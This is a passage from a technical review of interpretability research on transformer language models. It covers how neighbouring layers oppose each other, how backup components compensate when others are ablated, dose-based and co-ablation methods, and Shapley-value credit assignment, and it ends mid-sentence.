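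Layer $l+1$'s opposition to $c_l$ grew almost linearly as $\alpha$ rose and shrank as $\alpha$ fell. When the contribution was removed, the similarity became positive, so layer $l+1$ added some of what layer $l$ would have added, much like the repair that follows an ablation. Above $\alpha = 2$, where the contribution is more than three times its normal size, the opposition usually began to weaken.

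The second layer therefore responds to the first. The test doesn't show that the second layer singles out the first layer's contribution, because its input is one sum of everything written so far. It might oppose an equally large change from any source.

### The eigenvalue test

A layer could shrink the whole of the previous contribution a little, or remove some parts and keep others. To distinguish these, Patrawala and colleagues used the response $R\delta$ of layer $l+1$ to a small change $\delta$, where $R$ is the layer's Jacobian minus the identity. The layer opposes the change if $\delta \cdot R\delta$ is negative. That product stays the same if we replace $R$ with its symmetric part,

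$$S = \tfrac12\,(R + R^\top), \qquad \delta\cdot R\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot\delta)^2 ,$$

where the $q_i$ are the perpendicular eigenvectors of $S$ and the $\lambda_i$ are their eigenvalues. If $\lambda_i = -1$, adding one unit along $q_i$ makes the layer subtract one unit along $q_i$, which is full reversal. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that the layer adds another half unit, and 0 means that it leaves the direction alone. Suppose the previous layer wrote 2 along a direction with eigenvalue −1, and 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5. The response is −2 and +0.5, which leaves 0 and 1.5.

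Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases where neighbouring layers opposed each other and 50 where they did not. For each, they found the 50 eigenvectors along which the previous layer had written most. The eigenvalues formed two clusters in the opposing cases, one near −1 and another near 0.5, and a single peak at zero in the others. Layers in the opposing cases therefore treat different parts of the previous layer's contribution differently.

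The 50 directions account for just over 15% of the contribution's squared length. The 50 largest components of a random vector of this width would account for about 10%, so the test covers only a small part of what the previous layer wrote. The test also describes only small changes, since the linear approximation had an error of about 5% for changes up to a tenth of the contribution's size, while the correction in a normal run responds to the whole contribution.

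Almost three-quarters of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. This makes it more likely that layer $l+1$ opposes changes in general, not only those from layer $l$.

### Propose and reject

Patrawala and colleagues interpret these results with what they call the *propose-and-reject hypothesis*. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer, whose attention block can gather more context, removes the ones that don't fit. For the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones.

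If the hypothesis is right, a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer would pick up candidates that the next layer removes, which might be why many of its features seem irrelevant to the text. Steering might also need very large vectors because the next layer counteracts small ones.

However, Patrawala and colleagues state that they did not test the hypothesis. A test would require identifying the removed features and checking whether they were wrong for the context. The same feature should remain when the context supports it.

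### What successive differences do by arithmetic

Suppose someone measures the temperature of a room every hour with an unreliable thermometer. If one reading is too high, the change from the previous reading will tend to be positive and the change to the next reading negative. Successive changes are therefore negatively correlated, even though nothing corrects the thermometer.

The same arithmetic applies to a network's layers. Write the stream as

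$$x_l = s_l + e_l ,$$

where $s_l$ is a lasting part and $e_l$ is a temporary part, independent from one layer to the next. If the lasting part grows by $g_l$ at layer $l$, two successive contributions are

$$c_l = g_l + e_{l+1} - e_l, \qquad c_{l+1} = g_{l+1} + e_{l+2} - e_{l+1} .$$

They share only $e_{l+1}$, with opposite signs. Let $G$ be the average squared length of the growth and $E$ that of the temporary part, and suppose that different terms are unrelated. In a wide stream, the similarity is then about

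$$\cos(c_l, c_{l+1}) \approx \frac{-E}{G + 2E} .$$

With no lasting growth, the similarity between adjacent layers' contributions is −0.5. A similarity of −0.2 requires $G = 3E$, which means that 60% of each contribution's squared length is lasting, 20% is new temporary content, and 20% comes from removing the previous layer's temporary content. At −0.4, the lowest value Patrawala and colleagues report, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. Contributions from non-adjacent layers share no term, so their similarity is zero unless their lasting parts are related.

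The reversal is still real. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer subtracts it, whereas a thermometer's error disappears by itself because each reading is new. For $e_l$ to be temporary, layer $l$ has to add $-e_l$. If layers added unrelated vectors, the similarity would be zero.

The arithmetic weakens the case for interpreting reversal as *correction*, because it doesn't require the temporary part to be wrong. That part could be an intermediate result that the next layer uses and then removes. A negative similarity shows that some of what layers write lasts for only one layer, but it doesn't show why.

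### Could a fixed map produce the pattern?

A layer might also oppose the previous one without responding to context, by applying the same linear map to every state it receives. The table compares four simple rules with the measurements. The second rule assumes that the stream's size has settled.

| What each layer does | Similarity of neighbours | Two layers apart | Eigenvalues of $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
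| Clears the previous layer's temporary content and adds new content | −0.2 if 20% of each contribution is clearing | 0 | −1 in the cleared directions, 0 elsewhere |
| Shrinks the whole stream by 40% and adds unrelated content | −0.2 | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| Turns the stream by 30° in the same plane | +0.87 | +0.50 | −0.13 in that plane |
| Moves content to a new direction | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| *Measured* | about −0.2 | zero or positive | clusters near −1 and 0.5 |

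Uniform shrinkage doesn't explain this pattern, because it would also oppose contributions from two layers earlier. Repeating the same small turn doesn't explain it either, because each step would then point in nearly the same direction as the last.

The rule that moves content is harder to exclude. Suppose one layer moves a unit of content from direction $p$ to direction $q$, and the next moves it from $q$ to $r$. Their contributions are $-p + q$ and $-q + r$, which have a similarity of −0.5. Adding enough lasting content raises the similarity to −0.2. Yet no information has been lost, since the layers have only moved it to a different direction.

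The eigenvalue test doesn't distinguish between moving content to a new direction and deleting it. If a layer rotates a plane by an angle $\theta$, then $S$ has the eigenvalue $\cos\theta - 1$ there, which is −1 for a quarter turn. Taking the symmetric part discards whatever the layer writes at right angles to the change, including the moved content. An eigenvalue of −1 therefore means that content has left its old direction, but it may still be in the stream. Rotation alone can't produce the cluster near 0.5, because $\cos\theta - 1$ is never positive.

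In small models, fixed maps explain much of what layers write to the residual stream. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, fitted one linear map per layer to predict the next state of the stream from the current one, and tested it on other text. Scoring only the change between the two states makes this test harder, because neighbouring states are so similar that a map can otherwise score well by predicting almost no change. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, cite earlier work in which a near-perfect linear relation between neighbouring layers became much weaker without the residual part.

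In a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, Oskin found that the fixed map accounted for 74% of the change in the median layer, and a rotation alone for 63%. In a variant with a different activation function, the figures were 79% and 66%. These percentages are square roots of shares of squared length, so 74% corresponds to about 55% of the squared length and 63% to about 40%. They also do not measure whether the map predicts the right size or even the right sign. But when Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still produced the same token in a median of 92% of cases.

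So a fixed map could be responsible for much of the reversal. If it cleared certain directions on every token, the layer would pass both the scaling test and the eigenvalue test without evaluating their content. But GPT-2 is one of the families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no reversal, so a large fixed component evidently doesn't have to make neighbouring layers oppose each other. A better test would fit the maps in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, subtract their predictions from the contributions, and check whether the remainders still oppose each other.

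Much of the model's decision may lie in the remainder. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that the stream rotates almost rigidly from layer to layer, while the last few feed-forward blocks write the answer anew. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) approximated each layer with maps that process one token at a time. Larger approximation errors went with larger changes in the output when the approximation replaced the layer, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in Pythia models. However, these maps don't show how much is fixed, because Yoo fitted them separately around each state and they can change with it.

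Gahtan and colleagues found further signs in 16 language models that layers' contributions are related. Their measure runs from 0 to 1, so it can't show whether the contributions agree or oppose each other. It is also unaffected by rotations, so content that moves to a new direction still counts as similar.

### A correlation of −0.50 between weights

Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, reports what sounds like stronger evidence of the same thing. In SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer model, Wietrzykowski subtracted each layer's weights from the next layer's and correlated successive differences. The average correlation was between −0.497 and −0.505 for all seven types of weight matrix. Wietrzykowski suggests that each layer partly undoes the previous layer's transformation.

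This is the thermometer's arithmetic. If the weights of different layers are unrelated and have the same variance $v$, then successive differences share one layer's weights with opposite signs. Their covariance is $-v$ and each has variance $2v$, so the correlation is

$$\frac{-v}{2v} = -0.5 .$$

A network with independent random weights in every layer would give the same correlation. Each state of the residual stream is the previous state plus an update, but a layer's weights are not formed by adding to the previous layer's weights, so no layer has to subtract anything to produce the correlation. The result suggests that neighbouring layers have largely unrelated weights, and it is not evidence that they compensate for each other.

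### Weakening without subtraction

A layer's effect can also fade even if no component writes an output that opposes it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, studied how feed-forward blocks change the mixture of tokens represented at each position. Each block's input at a position already contains information from several tokens, and the block can strengthen some tokens' contributions relative to others.

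In BERT and GPT-2, the feed-forward block changed the mixture noticeably, but the residual connection and the next normalisation then undid much of this. The residual connection adds back the block's input, which in most layers was more than twice as long as the block's output. The normalisation's learned constants shrink certain entries of the vector, which tended to be those where the feed-forward output was largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest constants, the average change due to the feed-forward block fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2, on a scale where 0 means no change in the ranking of token influences.

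This can occur in GPT-2 because it is dilution and rescaling rather than reversal. GPT-2's normalisation shrinks only the copy of the stream that the next block receives. The large entries remain in the stream itself, where later blocks can still use them.

### From erasing to strengthening

Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's contribution with the whole residual stream it received, instead of with the previous layer's contribution. A negative similarity means that the layer reduces what is already in the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer's contribution was nearly at right angles to the stream, and the next few layers mostly strengthened it. The remaining layers in the first half mostly reduced it. Around the middle, the similarity abruptly became positive. From about the same depth onward, skipping a layer had less effect on later layers.

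If each layer partly reverses the one before, that would explain some of the erasing phase, because the stream includes the previous layer's contribution. Suppose the stream is the sum of 20 equally long contributions, each with a similarity of −0.2 to its neighbours and zero to the rest. The next layer's contribution then has a similarity of about −0.06 to the whole stream. A much more negative value would mean that layers also erase older content. Csordás and colleagues point out that the measure misses new features that a layer writes while it erases old ones.

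The neurons' weights suggest the opposite order. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the direction each MLP neuron detects with the direction it writes. An *enrichment* neuron adds more of what it detects, and a *depletion* neuron removes it. In all 12 models studied, including Llama 3.1 8B, the typical neuron tended towards enrichment in the early and middle layers and towards depletion in the late ones.

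Both findings can be true, because weights show what a neuron would do when active, not how often or how strongly it activates. A few very active depletion neurons could outweigh many enrichment neurons that are mostly inactive. Neurons can also erase as a group, when one detects a direction and another writes against it. Comparing each neuron's input with its own output would miss this. Measuring how much each type of neuron contributes on ordinary text would show which explanation is right.

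## Does a backup switch on, or was it pushing all along?

If a later component contributes more after an earlier one is ablated, there are two possible explanations. The later component may respond to the earlier one even in normal runs, so that ablation only removes what it was responding to. Or it may be dormant in normal runs and become active only when the earlier component fails. Researchers could measure a constant response in a normal run and use it to predict the effect of an ablation. A fully dormant backup has no effect in a normal run, so an account of how the model normally works would leave it out.

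Removing a component completely can't show whether a backup switches on or was active all along, because it gives only two measurements, one with the component and one without. Both a straight line and a sudden switch would fit those two points. Recent experiments therefore change the earlier component by varying amounts.

### Ablations as doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that compensation comes from a constant response. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. They measured the *verdict margin*, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one.

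In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, had a large effect on the verdict. Giving these neurons their values from the partner statement lowered the margin by 53–57%. However, this swap makes the core push the model toward the wrong verdict. If the response is linear, removing the core's information without reversing it would lower the margin by only about half as much.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's value on a statement and $a'$ its value on the partner. With $m = (a + a')/2$ and $\Delta = a' - a$, setting the neuron to any value $v$ gives it the *dose*

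$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner's value. At 0 the neuron is halfway between them and carries no information about which statement the model received.

In an invented example, the neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, so $m = 1$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation then gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−4) = −0.5 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron past the midpoint towards the wrong verdict. On the false partner, $\Delta$ is +4 and the dose is +0.5, so zero ablation weakens the signal without removing it. For another pair with values of 3 and 2, the dose on the first statement is −5. The dose from the same ablation therefore varies between prompts. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1.

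To measure how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues use a nested intervention:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose in two runs, one on the statement and one on its partner.
2. Record the later component's value in the partner run.
3. Copy this value into the run on the statement, with the core still at its dose, and measure how far the verdict margin falls.

The fall is the component's contribution $E$ at that dose. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their proposed law is a straight line,

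$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" comes from information that reaches the component by other routes, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component depends on the core. They call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a *counterweight* and one with a positive $\gamma$ a *relay*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a counterweight has own = −0.2 and $\gamma$ = −0.5:

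| Dose | State of the core | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.7 |
| 0 | Information removed | −0.2 |
| −1 | Partner's value | +0.3 |

When the core goes from +1 to 0, the component's opposition falls by 0.5. That drop would count as 0.5 of self-repair, even though nothing has switched on. At −1 the core favours the wrong verdict, so the component supports the right one by continuing to push against the core.

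### How well the lines fit

Ahmad and colleagues applied this test to 81 later components, including neurons and finer parts of attention heads. They had used the weights alone to choose components whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. For one Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong", the contribution, summed over the statement and its partner, was −2.1 in the normal run and +1.1 at a dose of −1.

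They fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance at these new doses. This is evidence of a smooth response, but not specifically of a straight line. Drawing straight segments between neighbouring measured points predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error, so the responses curve slightly. Beyond −1 they levelled off, and the law no longer held.

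Changes in normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three components checked. Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation played a larger role after ablations. The two results are compatible because deleting an output tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing it with one that favours the other verdict doesn't necessarily shrink it.

Removing the core's information would also leave most of a typical component's contribution in place. Among the 47 coupled components for which the calculation was possible, $\gamma$ made up a median of 39% of the normal contribution.

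The nested intervention can also make a switch look like a straight line. Suppose the core's value is +1 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner. A later neuron outputs zero unless the core is negative, in which case it raises the logit for "true" by the core's size. On true statements it is a dormant backup, since it does nothing until the core's value falls below zero. But the intervention compares its output on the two statements, where the core has opposite values:

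| Dose | Output on the true statement | Output on the false partner | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +½ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | ½ | 0 | +½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The measured contributions fall exactly on a straight line with a slope of −1. A threshold elsewhere would bend the line, so the results are evidence against many kinds of switch. To detect this one, researchers would need to plot the neuron's output for each statement separately.

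The study also covers only one task and one answer position. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies to components chosen for their readable labels, and a different selection could give a different ratio.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for further evidence in the weights by measuring how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions each later component detects. Within each model, this match had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of $\gamma$. It correlated about as well with the size of the normal contribution (0.68 to 0.86), which under the law equals own + $\gamma$. The weights can therefore help identify which components interact strongly with the core, but they don't isolate the slope or give its sign.

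### The dose law and the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The partner prompt swapped the two names, and the core was the pair of name movers in layer 9. Ten heads in the published circuit are in later layers, so they can respond to the core. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppressing head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Five heads that the paper classes as backups had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

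One of the other three heads had a curved response, apparently because it depended on the core mainly through the copy-suppressing head. When the researchers controlled that head as well, the response became nearly straight. For the main results on this task, they took the comparison value from the undamaged model instead of the altered partner run, so a switch would not cancel out as it does in the table. These lines are therefore better evidence of a gradual response.

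The last two heads had slopes indistinguishable from zero. Gong and colleagues use one of them, head 6 in layer 10, as their example of a dormant backup. When they ablated all three name movers, its direct contribution to the preference for the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits. The third name mover is in the same layer and can't affect head 6, so the rise must come from removing the other two, which are the heads that Ahmad and colleagues swapped.

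The head may respond to whether the name movers have copied a name, not to which name they copied. Exchanging the names changes only which name is copied, while ablation also changes whether one is copied. McDougall and colleagues found that most backups respond to something other than the "Mary" direction, which supports this explanation. The studies used different prompts and measures, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large. At the fitted slope, going from a dose of +1 to −1 would change this head's contribution by only 0.024.

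The claim that every ablation is a dose holds for a neuron, because its output is a single number and any replacement lies somewhere on the scale. It doesn't always hold for a head, whose output is a vector, because zero generally doesn't lie on the line between the head's outputs on two prompts. Setting a head's output to zero can therefore remove information that no dose on that line would change.

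### Searching for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues start from the possibility that a backup is dormant. In a simplified version of their argument, $q$ is the main component's signal and $b$ is the backup's output, and a logit equals

$$q + (1 - q)\,b .$$

In the normal run, $q = 1$ and $b = 1$. The logit is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. An irrelevant component with the same activation would give the same results on both tests. If we remove the main component, $q$ becomes 0 and the logit equals $b$, so the backup alone determines it. No score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the normal model can distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component.

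Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, therefore measures each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the otherwise intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the main components together, and use this damaged model as a new starting point.
3. Ablate the candidate in the damaged model and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

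A high score means that the candidate's effect grew. To measure the size of a change, they use the variance of the logit changes $v_i$, weighted by the model's normal token probabilities $p_i$:

$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i .$$

This ignores a shift that raises every logit equally, and it doesn't require the researcher to specify the right answer. The search needs two runs per candidate head plus two shared runs, which makes 284 runs for the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small. With 48 prompts, scoring every head took about 6 seconds in GPT-2 small and 6 minutes in Llama-3.1-8B.

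The method ranked a random one of the eight documented backup name movers above a random other head with probability 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. On the same measure, the best method based on gradients in the normal model scored 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect in the damaged model alone scored 0.758. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the normal and damaged models. Still, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups.

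To check that the method wasn't detecting damage in general, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They selected 16 that resembled the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt performance and changed the output. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers reduced the score to about 0.40. The backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to every disturbance of similar size.

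They also tested whether the heads they found could complete a circuit. They removed the name movers from the whole model and from the circuit alone, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell in each. For a circuit without backups, the two falls differed by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. The difference for the full documented circuit was 0.30.

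Evidence from other settings is weaker. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of repair. In eight other models, adding the induction heads the method selected improved circuits more than adding random heads. However, adding the selected heads worked better than adding each model's next strongest induction heads in only five of the eight. The method also requires the researcher to already know the main components.

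The backups in GPT-2 small can also be detected in normal runs, without ablation. Gong and colleagues could rank them almost as well (0.93) by checking which heads' outputs vary in size together with those of the name movers. Ranking heads by how much attention they pay to "Mary" did better, at 0.96. These results are consistent with the argument about dormant backups, because one ranking compares a head with the name movers and the other uses knowledge of the task. But they show that a head's role can be detected before the head has much effect on the answer.

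### A line or a threshold

Reducing the earlier component in small steps should distinguish a gradual response from a switch. A gradual response changes from the first step, while a component with a threshold does nothing until the signal falls low enough. Gong and colleagues tried this by scaling down the outputs of all three name movers:

| Share of name movers' output removed | Fall in preference for the right name when one backup is ablated | Size of backups' output relative to normal |
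|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.062 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 0.076 | 1.08 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 0.104 | 1.15 |

The backups' effect rises in nearly equal steps, with no sign of a threshold. It also starts at almost half its final value, so the backups are not fully dormant. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and they could rise steadily even if each head switched on at its own threshold, one at 20%, another at 40% and so on. A stricter test would measure one head on one prompt at a time.

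Even then, a straight line would not show that a component was active all along. In the formula $q + (1-q)\,b$, ablating the backup lowers the logit by $1 - q$. This is 0 in the normal run, 0.25 when a quarter of the main signal is gone, and 1 when all of it is gone. The backup's effect grows linearly, with no threshold, even though the backup is dormant in the normal run. Researchers therefore need to know both the shape of the response and the component's effect in the normal run.

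A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the normal run. If own is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is −0.3, the component contributes 0.5 in the normal run and 0.8 when the core's information is gone. As a group, the backup name movers also help in both cases, and help more without the core's information. The copy-suppressing head differs because it opposes the right name in the normal run.

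Both explanations can therefore hold in the same model, for different components, and the two methods tend to find different components. A component that stops opposing the answer usually has a smaller effect after the ablation, so conditional co-ablation ranks it low. The dose experiment can miss a backup that responds to something the two prompts share.

There is good evidence for a constant response in copy suppression and in many of the neurons in the true-or-false task. The backup name movers are partly active from the start, and their average response is gradual. Neither study found a component that stays completely inactive until a threshold and then takes over, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule one out.

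They also argue that self-repair has a single explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism was unlikely. But a straight line describes how a response varies, not what causes it. A head that suppresses repeated words and a neuron that cancels an earlier output could both fit the same line for different reasons.

### Why training might produce compensation

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup name movers, because a network trained with it would benefit from being able to work around missing parts. However, the Chinchilla model in which McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect was trained without dropout, and without stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may strengthen it. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout would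 show whether it does, and by how much.

Even without dropout, training can temporarily damage components, because an update that improves one may make another worse. A later component that corrects the resulting errors would reduce the training loss. Most of these disturbances should be small, so they are more likely to produce gradual correction than a backup that switches on only after complete failure.

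A fully dormant backup is hard to explain this way. In the formula above, the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero whenever the main component works perfectly, so those examples can't train the backup or maintain it. Dropout would create examples where the main component falls short, but ordinary text could too, if the main component handles some sentences badly. In that case the backup would regularly contribute on those sentences and would look dormant only on the prompts that researchers chose.

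The cause, whatever it is, seems to operate before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues found that the main counterweights also responded in the base versions of their four models. In Qwen, these components restored 22–27% of the lost verdict margin before instruction tuning and only 9–10% after. Their absolute effects were often larger after tuning, but the total margin had grown even more.

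Compensation might also be a side effect of how layers normally work. The iterative inference hypothesis is that each layer makes a small improvement to the model's current prediction. If an earlier component is missing, the prediction that reaches later layers is worse, so they make larger improvements. Rushing and Nanda discuss this as a speculative explanation with preliminary evidence.

For example, suppose the ideal logit is 4 and two later layers each close half the remaining gap. Starting from 3, the layers add 0.5 and 0.25, for a final logit of 3.75. If ablating an earlier component lowers the starting point to 2, they add 1.0 and 0.5 and reach 3.5. The later layers reduce the drop from 1.0 to 0.25, though both were already active before the ablation. The same rule can make a layer oppose earlier components. If they overshoot to 5, the next layer adds −0.5, and if an ablation lowers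 the 5 to 3, it adds +0.5 instead. In both cases, the amount a layer adds falls linearly as the incoming logit rises, as in the dose law.

The hypothesis is attractive because it explains backups and counterweights with one rule and doesn't assume that training prepared the model for ablations. But a general tendency to correct errors should respond to any damage that has the same effect on the prediction. The backups in GPT-2 small did not respond this way when Gong and colleagues removed other heads, even though the damage was similar. This evidence is not conclusive, because they matched the damage that remained after compensation, so the initial damage may have differed. Some of the heads they removed may also have provided information that the backups need.

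The results of Csordás and colleagues also fit iterative inference only partly. In Llama 3.1 70B, late layers seemed to refine the current prediction, but skipping one of them changed the later ones relatively little. If each layer were closing the gap left by earlier layers, we would expect the later ones to change more. Iterative inference may therefore describe some of the compensation without explaining why particular heads respond to the loss of particular others.

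## Dividing credit among redundant and interacting components

If a backup can take over from a removed component, it is reasonable to give both some credit for the model's answer, but each one's share depends on how a researcher measures it. The same problem arises with components that work only in combination.

Suppose a logit is the sum of three parts. Components A and B form an OR gate, which adds 2 if at least one of them is active. C and D form an AND gate, which adds 3 only if both are active. E adds 1.8 whenever it is active. All five are active in the normal run, so the logit is 6.8. None is active in the corrupted run, so the logit is 0.

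| Measure | A and B | C and D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall when one component is removed from the normal run | 0 each | 3 each | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Rise when one component is restored in the corrupted run | 2 each | 0 each | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Fall when the whole gate is removed | 2 together | 3 together | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Shapley value | 1 each | 1.5 each | 1.8 | 6.8 |

Single removal ranks C and D first, single restoration ranks A and B first, and Shapley values rank E first, even though all the numbers are correct. Removing a whole gate measures the pair's combined effect but doesn't determine how to divide credit between its two components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that both gates have counterparts in transformers. Backup heads act like an OR gate, and a head that needs an earlier head's output acts like part of an AND gate.

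### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the components in the set $S$ are active. For $n$ components, the value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the amount that $i$ adds when the components become active one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A adds 2 in the half of the orders where it comes before B and nothing in the other half, so its value is 1.

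Shapley values are the only scores that meet four requirements: the scores sum to the total, interchangeable components get equal scores, a component that never changes the output scores zero, and the scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores. The second requirement forces A and B to split their 2 equally, which is a reasonable convention even though no part of the network computes half of the 2.

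The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because the formula needs the output for all $2^n$ sets. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) divides a model's answer among the tokens of a question and an image. It describes a common shortcut, which is to estimate the values by regression on a sample of sets. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, also used sampling to score the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed its accuracy. This shows that the method finds filters that are important as a group, but it doesn't test whether each filter's share of the credit is right.

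*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy in Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another shortcut, which gives each head its own score plus half the sum of its interactions with the other heads. This is exact for the gates above. For A, it gives 2 + ½(2 − 2 − 2) = 1. But it ignores interactions among three or more components. If a three-member AND or OR gate adds 1, each member's true value is ⅓, but the shortcut gives 0.

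### Two causes, or a cause and its understudy

Philosophers met the same difficulty long before neural networks existed. David Lewis formalised the counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Ablation tests for this kind of dependence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two standard problems for the theory to interpretability research.

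In an example of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking doesn't depend on either one individually. A neuron whose response levels off could produce the same pattern. If its output is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and two earlier neurons each raise $s$ by 6 from a starting value of −3, the output is 0.05 with neither, 0.95 with one and 0.9999 with both. Removing just one of the earlier neurons therefore lowers the output by only 0.05.

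In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and argues that simple ablation finds the main component but misses the backup. This holds only when the backup compensates for part of the loss, because if it compensates fully, ablating the main component has no visible effect and both are missed.

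Take the earlier example in which head A adds 1.0 to the preference for the right answer, and head B adds 0.8 only if A is missing:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the normal run | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fall when removed alone | 0.2 | 0 |
| Rise when restored alone | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.4 |

B gets 40% of the credit by Shapley value, although it wrote nothing in the normal run. If both heads were always active and a later layer levelled off, each set of heads could produce the same output as it does here, and the Shapley values would again be 0.6 and 0.4. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what each head writes in the normal run.

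If the aim is to explain the answer the model actually gave, A deserves the credit. B matters for predicting what the model will do if A is damaged. Real cases are less clear-cut. For example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are partly active even when nothing is damaged.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each contribution is still measurable.

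### Influence that stops partway

A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. In a standard example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker, who would also have lived if it had never moved.

If head N completely cancels head P's effect on the logit, removing P leaves the logit unchanged, even though N's output depends on P and the logit depends on N.

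Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2016) that together guarantee that if A influences B and B influences C, then A influences C. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every path from A to C must pass through B. The second condition fails for P and N, because P also writes to the logit directly. Mueller suggests that influence would carry through if B were the whole residual stream after a layer, since everything passes through it. That satisfies the second condition but not the first. A head might change the stream only in a direction that the output does not depend on. The head would then affect the stream, and the stream would affect the output, but the head would not affect the output.

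A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output can therefore miss the steps that build an intermediate result. Mueller gives the example of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but the study's circuit included nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the target. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

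Keeping every local influence would make a circuit too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping some and using varied text to filter out those that matter only for a few inputs.

### How large the interactions are

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model. Its *interaction term* for one component is the effect of removing it from the normal run minus the effect of restoring it in the corrupted run. In the first table, this is −2 for A, +3 for C and 0 for E. The term equals

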